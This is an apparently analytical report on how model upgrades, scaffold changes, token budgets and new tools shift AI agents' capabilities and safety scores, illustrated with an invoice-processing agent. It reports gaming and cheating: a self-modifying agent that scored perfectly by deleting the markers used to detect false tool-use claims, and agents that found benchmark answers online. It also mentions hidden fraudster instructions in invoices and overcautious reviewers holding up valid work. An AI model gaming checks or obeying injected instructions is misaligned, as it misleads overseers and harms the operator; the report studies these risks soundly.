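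Some of these losses may be noise, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If a model gets a case right with probability $p$, it will get it right in one run and wrong in the next with probability $p(1-p)$. Suppose the old model always gets 160 of the invoices right, always gets 20 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It will average 170 correct answers, and a second run will on average show five "lost" and five "gained" cases. The wholesaler should run both models several times on the eight lost invoices before drawing a conclusion about them.

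Liu and colleagues compared an old and a new model on 100 requests that an agent had to sort by intent. The old model got 75 right and the new one 79. The new model gained 7 cases that the old one had got wrong, but lost 3 that the old one had got right. On questions about financial reports, losses outnumbered gains by 17 to 12 in 300 paired runs and by 7 to 3 in another 100.

This is weak evidence about any particular model. Liu and colleagues worked from existing records, could not confirm which provider's model had run in the intent test, and found conflicting model information in the financial test. The changes in results may also be mostly noise. Only ten of the 100 intent cases changed, and in an experiment they cite on hard programming tasks, rerunning with nothing changed typically flipped 13% of results between pass and fail.

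To deal with the noise, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 benchmark questions 50 times each to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably gained or lost if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions. When they checked the method by shuffling the answers between models 1,000 times, it found no reliable change in at least 95% of the shuffles.

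| Replacement | Subject | Change in average (points) | Reliably gained | Reliably lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instruction following | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
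| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instruction following | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every replacement, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, produced both gains and losses in every subject. In two subjects the newest model was worse on average than the one it replaced. This is compatible with the kind of long-run progress METR measures, since a model that handles much longer tasks can still be worse at following exact instructions.

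These percentages don't transfer directly to other work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they sent single questions instead of running agents. An invoice agent that almost never fails would probably show a smaller share of changed cases. But an agent makes many model calls for each task, so one changed early answer can alter everything that follows.

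The study also shows that a single before-and-after test is unreliable. Across all comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses. When they drew one answer per question from each model, they saw 175 apparent losses, only 87 of which were among the 202. The other 88 were not reliable losses, and eight of them were on questions where the new model was reliably better. A wholesaler that runs each test invoice once could easily miss a real loss and spend a week investigating a false one.

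### Tool use, refusals and inherited permissions

After a model change, an agent can also reach the same answer through different steps. Vo and colleagues expect this where instructions are ambiguous. One version may take a cautious option and the next a bolder one, so the agent may call different tools or call them in a different order. If the prompt tells the invoice agent to "resolve small discrepancies", the old model might ask a clerk while the new one edits the ledger. Both could still produce the right total. The expectation is reasonable, but Vo and colleagues did not measure the effect of upgrading. They compared models side by side and did not follow one agent through an upgrade.

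The evidence on refusals is weaker still. *AI Assurance* warns that a newer model may apply safety constraints more aggressively, but it gives no measurements. Xu and Wu recorded only ten refusals in 135,000 answers, which isn't informative because their questions were about knowledge, mathematics and formatting. A stricter model might refuse to examine a suspicious attachment, while a more compliant one might carry out an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. If the wholesaler accepted a risk partly because the old model refused such instructions, it has to test whether the new model refuses them too, since nothing in these studies suggests that it will.

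The agent's permissions are also worth reviewing, even though nobody has changed them. The wholesaler may have given its agent a code interpreter on the company network when the model couldn't do much damage with it. If an attacker gains control of the agent, the same access is more dangerous with a model that is much better at finding weaknesses in networks. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. But they are a reason for the wholesaler to check why it accepted the access in the first place. If it did so because the old model was weak, rather than because the access was safe, the replacement is a material change.

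### Prompts and scaffolds fitted to the old model

The scaffold that remains after a replacement often contains workarounds for the old model. For example, developers may have added a warning because the model kept confusing two date formats, split a task into small steps because it lost track of long ones, or written a parser that expects its answer format. The new model may not need these workarounds, and some can make it perform worse.

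Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers adapted a scaffold to a weak model, and the experimenters then trained the model further on complete examples of expert work. With the adapted scaffold, the further training made the model worse on all seven business tasks, by 4 to 30 points. With an unadapted scaffold, the same kind of training raised average success from 29.2% to 35.5%. The training seems to have disrupted ways of working that the model had developed with the adapted scaffold. The experimenters trained one model further and did not move to a new generation, but their results show that a change that improves performance in one scaffold can reduce it in another.

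A more ordinary problem is that a new model may format its output differently. Xu and Wu found a 3.9-point drop in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, but almost all of it disappeared when they ignored small differences in formatting. An invoice program that needs an exact format would fail on those answers, while a more tolerant parser might recover most of them without any change to the model.

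Limits on answer length can have a similar effect. Sol used 36% more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per request than GPT-5.5 on the instruction test. A limit of 5,000 tokens per request would have cut off fewer than 5% of GPT-5.5's answers but more than 5% of Sol's. The problem is probably larger for long agent tasks, because AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. Some settings cause outright failure. Kim describes replacement models that reject a setting the old model accepted, so changing the model name isn't enough to get the application working again.

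A test run immediately after the swap can therefore understate what the new model can do. Suppose the wholesaler tests both models with the old prompt and with a prompt rewritten for the new model, and gets these success rates:

| | Old prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 84% |
| New model | 83% | 92% |

On the day of the swap, the wholesaler's agent would be two points worse than the original. After a few weeks of prompt editing, it would be seven points better. The rewritten prompt raises the new model's result by nine points and lowers the old model's by one, so the prompt's effect depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of four-way comparison, with repeated runs and separate counts of gained and lost cases, but haven't yet run it.

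The wholesaler may test the new model on Monday, find that it is no more capable than the old one and close the safety assessment. Over the following weeks, prompt edits that each look minor can together bring out abilities that the assessment never examined. Before closing the assessment, it is safer to test both the exact configuration that will go live and the new model with a prompt and scaffold that suit it. The live configuration shows how the agent will behave at first, and the adapted one gives a better idea of what it could soon do.

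Companies that replace models regularly already do some of this work for quality reasons. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month and has to change models about once a year. Its developers try not to judge a candidate model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) sets out a procedure used at the software company Tursio: run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, repeat until everything passes, and then test the existing workload. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure cut that to a couple of weeks.

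Rewriting prompts can also introduce new errors. In the intent test that Liu and colleagues describe, a revised prompt corrected two of the new model's 21 errors but made the model fail one of the 79 cases it had got right. The operator should therefore repeat every test after the last edit, including those that passed earlier.

The agent's stored notes need testing too, because the new model has to interpret what the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating a model upgrade as a memory migration, which means testing the new model on the existing notes and keeping the original records where policy allows. For the wholesaler, a note such as "supplier rounds up, ignore" may have been safe shorthand for ignoring differences of a few cents. A new model could apply it to any discrepancy on that supplier's invoices.

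## Changing the scaffold code

An operator can also keep the base model and change the software around it, which happens far more often than replacing the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source coding agents, compared with fewer than one a week for the code editor VS Code. Most such agents install updates automatically or repeatedly prompt the user to install them. If the wholesaler had built its invoice agent on one of these products, the change $S \to S'$ could take effect overnight without anyone at the company deciding to make it.

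Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, because a computer can grade their work. Many studies use SWE-bench or SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Each task gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source project, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. Coding scaffolds have their own commands for searching and editing files, so replacing one usually changes both $S$ and $T$. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, suggests cleaner experiments that hold the tools fixed and vary only the loop.

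### How each part can help or hurt

The loop determines how much freedom the model has. *Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds in which the model picks every action from pipelines in which the scaffold fixes the stages and the model only supplies each stage's output. A fixed pipeline would make the invoice agent check for duplicates every time, whereas an agent that picks its own actions might skip the check. But when an invoice arrives as a blurred photograph, the freer agent can try another way of reading it, while the pipeline probably fails.

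The scaffold also controls how the model sees its work. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, designed file-viewing, search and editing commands for a language model instead of giving it an ordinary command line. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with these commands and 11.0% with the command line alone. They then altered one feature at a time:

| Version of the interface | Tasks solved |
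|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No automatic check for syntax errors after an edit | 15.0% |
| Whole file on display instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time instead of a summary | 12.0% |
| No search command at all | 15.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five tool outputs | 15.0% |

A badly designed search command led to worse results than having no search command, apparently because the model kept paging through results. The three-point differences could be noise, since identical reruns of a coding agent can differ by that much, but the seven-point gap between the full interface and the command line is harder to explain as noise.

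The system prompt goes to the model with every call, so its length affects cost as well as behaviour. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, the scaffold may summarise or delete older material, which is called context management. In the invoice agent, this could keep a long task from failing, but it could also delete the only message in which a supplier announced new bank details. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied such parts separately within one fixed loop, in 176 matched settings. Context management let runs continue for longer without much change in how the agent worked, and a planning step changed when runs stopped.

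Retries and self-checks can raise or lower success, depending on the quality of the check. Suppose the agent gets an invoice right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. A self-check accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and the scaffold retries until the check accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

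With $p = 0.8$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.4$, accuracy rises from 80% to about 90%. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, which can happen when the same model repeats its own mistake, accuracy stays at 80% and the retries only cost money. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones ($a = 0.6$, $b = 0.9$), accuracy falls to about 73%. The formula leaves out the risk of repeating an action. If the bank executes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, a scaffold that tries again will pay the supplier twice.

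The main agent can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are additional model calls. Sub-agents can search several places at once or compare alternative plans, but each one has only the information the scaffold passes to it. A sub-agent that receives the invoice without the purchase order can't detect that the amounts differ.

### Comparisons with the model held fixed

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts, several file tools and automatic context management. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Liu and Han also reran many combinations with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lack. They kept the agents offline because in early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix.

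| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard tasks | 36, 37, 36 solved | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks | 24, 23 solved | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 other tasks | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 other tasks | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |

Where a cell has several numbers, they are from repeated runs. No scaffold was best for every model. On the hard tasks, swapping the scaffold and rerunning with no change each altered the result of a median of 13% of tasks, compared with 26% for swapping the model. The study ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of its twelve comparisons on the larger set.

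In the exceptions, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A finding that one scaffold beats another is therefore of little use to an operator unless the test used the operator's own model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 642 tasks. Accuracy barely differed across three scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but with the model Inkling, one scaffold trailed the others by 5.8 to 7.5 points.

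Critics suspected that METR's time horizon estimates were too low because METR used its own simple scaffolds instead of the products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and observing the result. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which uses sub-agents to propose and rate several actions before executing one.

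METR found no significant advantage for either product. When it repeatedly resampled the results to measure their uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The comparison put the products at a slight disadvantage, since preliminary data suggest that METR paired each model with the better of METR's two scaffolds. METR's versions of the products were also rough, and people normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's tasks run without a human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. Still, if years of product engineering had doubled the time horizon, the results should have shown some sign of it.

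Other researchers report much larger effects. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold can shift SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some extreme cases come from faulty connections. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. So mature scaffolds that work properly often perform alike, especially with strong models, but a scaffold that drops answers or mishandles a tool can keep a model from using most of its abilities. An operator can't tell in advance whether an update will have a small effect or a large one.

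### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Most operators stay with one product and accept its updates, so comparing rival products is a little artificial. Ben Sghaier and colleagues instead tested 35 successive releases of one coding agent, Qwen Code, with the same model throughout. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks. The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time, but some of the earliest versions reached 39% and one in the middle fell to 23%.

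Noise probably explains only part of that range. The two runs gave different results on 12.3% of task attempts, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for a release's average. Both extremes lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, so some updates very likely made the agent better or worse, although it did not improve overall.

Token use did rise, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest nine. One update, released a day after its predecessor, left the success rate at 26% but raised token use by 52% and tool calls from about 7 to more than 10 per task. It rewrote the search commands and changed how the model saw their output. All the code had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs, not how the agent behaves. For an agent with live tools, more calls per task also mean more actions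 for a supervisor to follow.

Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. Changes to security code were mostly neutral, but the study measured only bugs fixed, tokens and tool calls, and an edit that opened a hole in the sandbox could leave all three unchanged.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model. When the scaffold Goose got stuck, it tended to stop. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up its allotted steps, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns held for both models. If an invoice agent stops, a clerk can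 deal with it, but a plausible wrong answer may lead to an incorrect payment. Vo and colleagues likewise found that scaffolds whose final figures were about equally accurate deviated from the required steps in different ways.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

A scaffold also limits how much computing the model may use. It may cap the total tokens for a task, the length of one response, the number of steps or the time a command can run. A related setting, reasoning effort, influences how long a model thinks before it answers. An operator can change any of these by editing one number, without changing the loop or the prompt.

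Researchers can estimate the effect of a smaller budget from runs they already have. If run $i$ used $u_i$ tokens, the success rate at a budget of $B$ is approximately

$$\hat{s}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ succeeded and } u_i \le B].$$

METR used this method, which counts every run still in progress at $B$ as a failure. The estimate is approximate because an agent that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently, and the method does not cover budgets larger than those tested. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

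That result concerns one model in one scaffold. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits in cyber tests, which suggests the opposite. Extra tokens don't help if the agent has already chosen a wrong approach. In the Qwen Code experiment, failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones.

The limit on the length of a single response explains part of OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Liu and Han repeated the affected tasks with a higher limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase could be due to chance ($p = 0.076$), though the mechanism makes a real effect plausible.

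Whether a reasoning setting raises or lowers scores can depend on the scaffold. Turning off thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered mini-SWE-agent's score on the hard tasks by 11 points. With Claude Code and OpenCode, scores rose by 2 to 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero on 45 tasks. A safety assessment should therefore state the budget and reasoning effort it used. If the wholesaler tests its agent with a limit of 50 steps per invoice and later allows 500, the old test doesn't show what the agent might do after step 50.

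### Safety scores move too

Developers usually measure safety by sending questions straight to the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the resulting scores change when the model runs inside a scaffold. The study used six models and four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop with simple tools, a pair in which a critic reviews the first answer, and "map-reduce", which splits a question among sub-agents and combines their replies. The comparison covers 60,112 scored answers, and Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the answers.

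| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | ReAct (points) | Critic (points) | Map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

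Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the two points that Gringras had defined in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from the scaffold usually failing to pass the answer options to the sub-agents. When Gringras restored the options for five models on 200 questions, Opus recovered about 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The fall in scores therefore doesn't show that the models became less honest or more biased by the same amount. It may still matter to an operator, because a scaffold that loses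 answer options could also lose a restriction such as "never pay a new account without approval".

The critic's average effect was small, but its effect on some bias questions was large. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage didn't. In a related experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and made the reviewer's instructions about bias more forceful. Accuracy fell in all six models, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, as answers shifted towards "cannot be determined". If the wholesaler added a reviewer with stern instructions about fraud, its agent might similarly hold up valid invoices.

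These are question-and-answer tests with scaffolds that Gringras built for the purpose, so they don't measure whether an agent would misuse a payment tool. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build much of the experiment, though the map-reduce loss persists when that model is excluded. Even so, the results and OpenAI's preliminary finding on attacks outside a task's bounds are a good reason to repeat safety tests after a scaffold change.

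### What tests missed at Anthropic and xAI

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products. The API, through which customers call the model directly, was unaffected, so retesting the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

| Change | In force | Result of checks before release |
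|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter delays on most tasks |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use |
| Prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks of testing |

Tests detected the effect of lower reasoning effort, and Anthropic accepted the loss in exchange for speed. Users disagreed with that tradeoff. Its staff had judged the size of the effect correctly but misjudged how much it mattered to users.

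Anthropic meant to clear the model's earlier thinking once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Tests that start with a fresh session can't trigger this bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. Anthropic later ran its code review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

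The prompt instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might trade away quality, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual release. It will have more staff use the same version as the public.

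This is the company's own account of its mistakes, and it does not state how many tasks went wrong. The dates show why such faults are hard to trace. Two of the changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different users, so the complaints looked like a general decline.

Gradual releases can also make a change harder to date. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic updates its research agent by running old and new versions side by side, so that agents in the middle of a task can finish. Both configurations are in use for a while, so an investigator needs to know which one handled each task.

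In July 2025, the account that xAI's chatbot Grok uses to reply to people on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI publicly blamed an update to scaffold code upstream of the bot and independent of the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post and not to be afraid of offending people. According to xAI, these instructions were active for about 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts. The company then tested the instructions separately to find the harmful lines, and removed the code.

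xAI has an interest in placing the fault outside its model, and the model did have to be capable of writing such posts. But even on xAI's account, a test of the model with its intended prompt would have missed the problem, because the live system was sending a different prompt. A check on the text that actually reached the model, together with a few hostile posts as test input, might have caught it.

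### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a coding agent edits its own scaffold while the model's parameters stay fixed. The system keeps an archive of working versions of the agent. In each round, it picks a version, which proposes and writes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting version. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing commands, better management of long contexts and a way to review several candidate solutions.

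The 30-point gain is much larger than the differences between Claude Code and its rivals, probably because the starting point was a bare scaffold around an older model, which left obvious improvements to find. Choosing the best of many versions by score also favours lucky ones, but the improved scaffold helped other models too, so the gain was probably not all luck.

The search as a whole is learning, since each version builds on what worked in earlier ones. But each rewrite is also a dated change to a file, which an operator can test before use. It counts as an event, a configuration change, when an agent doing live work starts running the new code. Versions that stay in the archive don't affect the operator.

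The operator should then compare the new version with the last one it assessed, because small rewrites can add up, as separately added tools can. If the agent rewrites itself every few minutes while deployed, the operator can't run a full assessment each time. It could instead hold the rewrites and release them in batches, or let the agent edit only the parts of the scaffold for which the assessment covered a range of changes.

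The agent must not have access to the code that grades it. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, without solving the problem.

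## Granting new tools

An operator can change what an agent can do by giving it another tool, $T \to T'$, even if the model and the scaffold stay the same. The wholesaler might add a calculator, a code interpreter or a web browser to its invoice agent. Each affects capability differently, and the size of the effect depends on the model as much as on the tool.

### How a tool adds capability

A calculator replaces one of a language model's weak skills. The model does arithmetic by predicting text and sometimes gets a long sum wrong, whereas the calculator is exact. The gain can't exceed the share of tasks where arithmetic was the only problem. If most of the invoice agent's mistakes come from matching an invoice to the wrong order, a calculator will hardly help.

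A code interpreter gives the model feedback. The agent can write a script to reconcile two ledgers, run it, read the error message and correct the script. In the earlier retry example, 40% of wrong answers got through and accuracy was 90%. If running the code cut that share to 5%, accuracy would rise to about 99%. The feedback helps only if the model can understand the error and fix it.

A browser makes new tasks possible. Even a very capable model can't find out whether a supplier closed last week if all its information is older than that. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model can't answer questions about an attached file until a tool extracts the contents.

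One formula covers all three cases. Suppose a task has one step that a tool could do, and the model gets everything else right with probability $r$. It gets this step right with probability $s$ on its own and with probability $u$ using the tool, which means choosing the tool, giving it the right input and reading its output correctly. If the agent always uses the tool for this step, its success rate changes by

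$$r(u - s).$$

With $r = 0.9$, the same tool can have very different effects:

| Model and task | $s$ | $u$ | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already good at the step | 0.97 | 0.99 | +2 |
| Weak at the step, good with the tool | 0.60 | 0.99 | +35 |
| Weak at the step, poor with the tool | 0.60 | 0.40 | −18 |
| Can't do the step alone, poor with the tool | 0 | 0.05 | +5 |
| Can't do the step alone, fairly good with the tool | 0 | 0.70 | +63 |

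The formula assumes that the tool leaves $r$ unchanged, but in practice an extra tool can distract the model from parts of the task that don't need it.

### One model, with and without tools

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial exams. Each score is the average of three runs, either without tools or with a command line and web access.

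| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | +0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | +3.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1% | 91.5% | +18.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1% | 74.7% | +15.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | +29.9 |

Claude Fable 5 had little room to improve with tools, but GLM 5.3 Flash could use them to look up information it lacked. Across the four models whose commands the researchers analysed, agents searched the web in 56 to 66% of tasks, most often consulting the Japanese government's database of statutes, and did calculations in 9 to 28%. With tools, GLM 5.3 Flash scored about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash did without them (88.8%). If an operator accepted a risk because a model lacked specialist knowledge, web access can immediately remove that reason.

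The measured gains are probably somewhat larger than the tools' real effect. Each score with tools is the best from two or three scaffolds, and in the runs without tools, several models, including GLM 5.3 Flash, sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. Some of those models' improvement may come from working over several turns rather than from the tools.

Weaker models also gained the most in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), which gave models extra tools for finding the function a programmer needs to change. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the right function among its first ten suggestions 1.3% of the time with plain text search and 7.2% with the extra tools. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 11.4% to 21.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter model from 28.9% to 31.4%. Even with the tools, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than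 the largest model without them.

A tool that is hard to operate can reverse this pattern. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry and a simulator that could compute the answers. Each model had to write an input file, run the simulator and find the right number in the output. In one version, the model received an outline of the output and had to open the relevant part. In the other, it received the output itself, up to a length limit.

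| Model | Best score without the simulator | With an outline of the output | With the output itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

A model's score without the simulator was a poor predictor of its score with it. GPT-5.4 started lowest in this table and doubled its score, while Gemini started near the top and lost 17 points when given the outline. Gemini used so many of its 24 permitted steps looking through the output that it often never gave an answer. When it received the output directly, it gained 6.5 points instead, so a small change in what the tool returned determined whether the tool helped.

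With the simulator, models also got some questions wrong that they had got right when answering directly. GPT-5.1 gained 62 questions and lost 32. Zhang and colleagues treat such losses as regressions due to tool use, but most may be lucky guesses that the models didn't repeat. The questions had four options, and direct answers were right only 27 to 42% of the time. With the simulator, Opus got 83.3% of the questions it had first got right and 83.5% of the whole set, so it did about as well on the questions it had supposedly known as on the set overall. The two figures are within about five points for three of the other four models, and within eight for GPT-5.4.

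Tools still raise frontier models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and automatic shortening of its context. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's results for V4-Pro-0813 as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. Both sets of figures come from the developers, and Anthropic's comparison changes part of the scaffold as well as the tools.

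Web access can also inflate a score if the model finds the answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers for Mythos Preview and had another model check the transcripts. Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score of the earlier Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection found three more cases of cheating. That correction is much smaller than the gains from tools, though it covers only the cheating Anthropic could detect.

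*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) argues that a model with a code interpreter, a calculator and a browser is not the same cognitive system as the model alone. Even without this argument, the results above show that a score without tools can't serve as an upper limit for an agent that has them. But scores with tools are harder to compare. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt affected comparisons between models more when they used tools than when they reasoned without them.

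### The same browser before and after training

Developers can train models to browse better. In *DynaWeb* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary prompting completed 2.4% of a set of tasks on live websites. DynaWeb-8B, a model of the same nominal size trained to browse, completed 38.7%, more than the general-purpose GPT-4o (31.1%). All three could use the websites, so access alone doesn't explain the gap, though differences other than browsing training may explain part of it.

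*WebExplorer* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it follows one model through training. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, the model's score rose from 7.9% to 15.7% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Its average number of tool calls per question rose from about 11 to more than 16 as it learned to keep searching instead of stopping at an early result.

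In the formula, training raised $u$ while the tool stayed the same. So a browser that adds almost nothing when the wholesaler first connects it may add a lot after the wholesaler switches to a model that can browse well.

### When more tools make an agent worse

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An operator connects an agent to an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it offers and runs them on request. The server may later change this list.

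Connecting an agent to one server can add many tools and a lot of text to its input. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single server can have from 10 to more than 100 tools, each with a description of 200 to 800 tokens. A hundred tools would therefore add 20,000 to 80,000 tokens before the agent started a task. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that tool descriptions can take up more than 50,000 tokens, and that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and supplying the wrong parameters.

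*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models connected to 30 sets of MCP tools on 25 existing benchmarks. Performance fell by 9.5% on average, with the largest drop in programming. Qwen-2.5's success rate on one set of programming problems fell from 79% to 38%. The models also had to read 3 to 237 times as many tokens.

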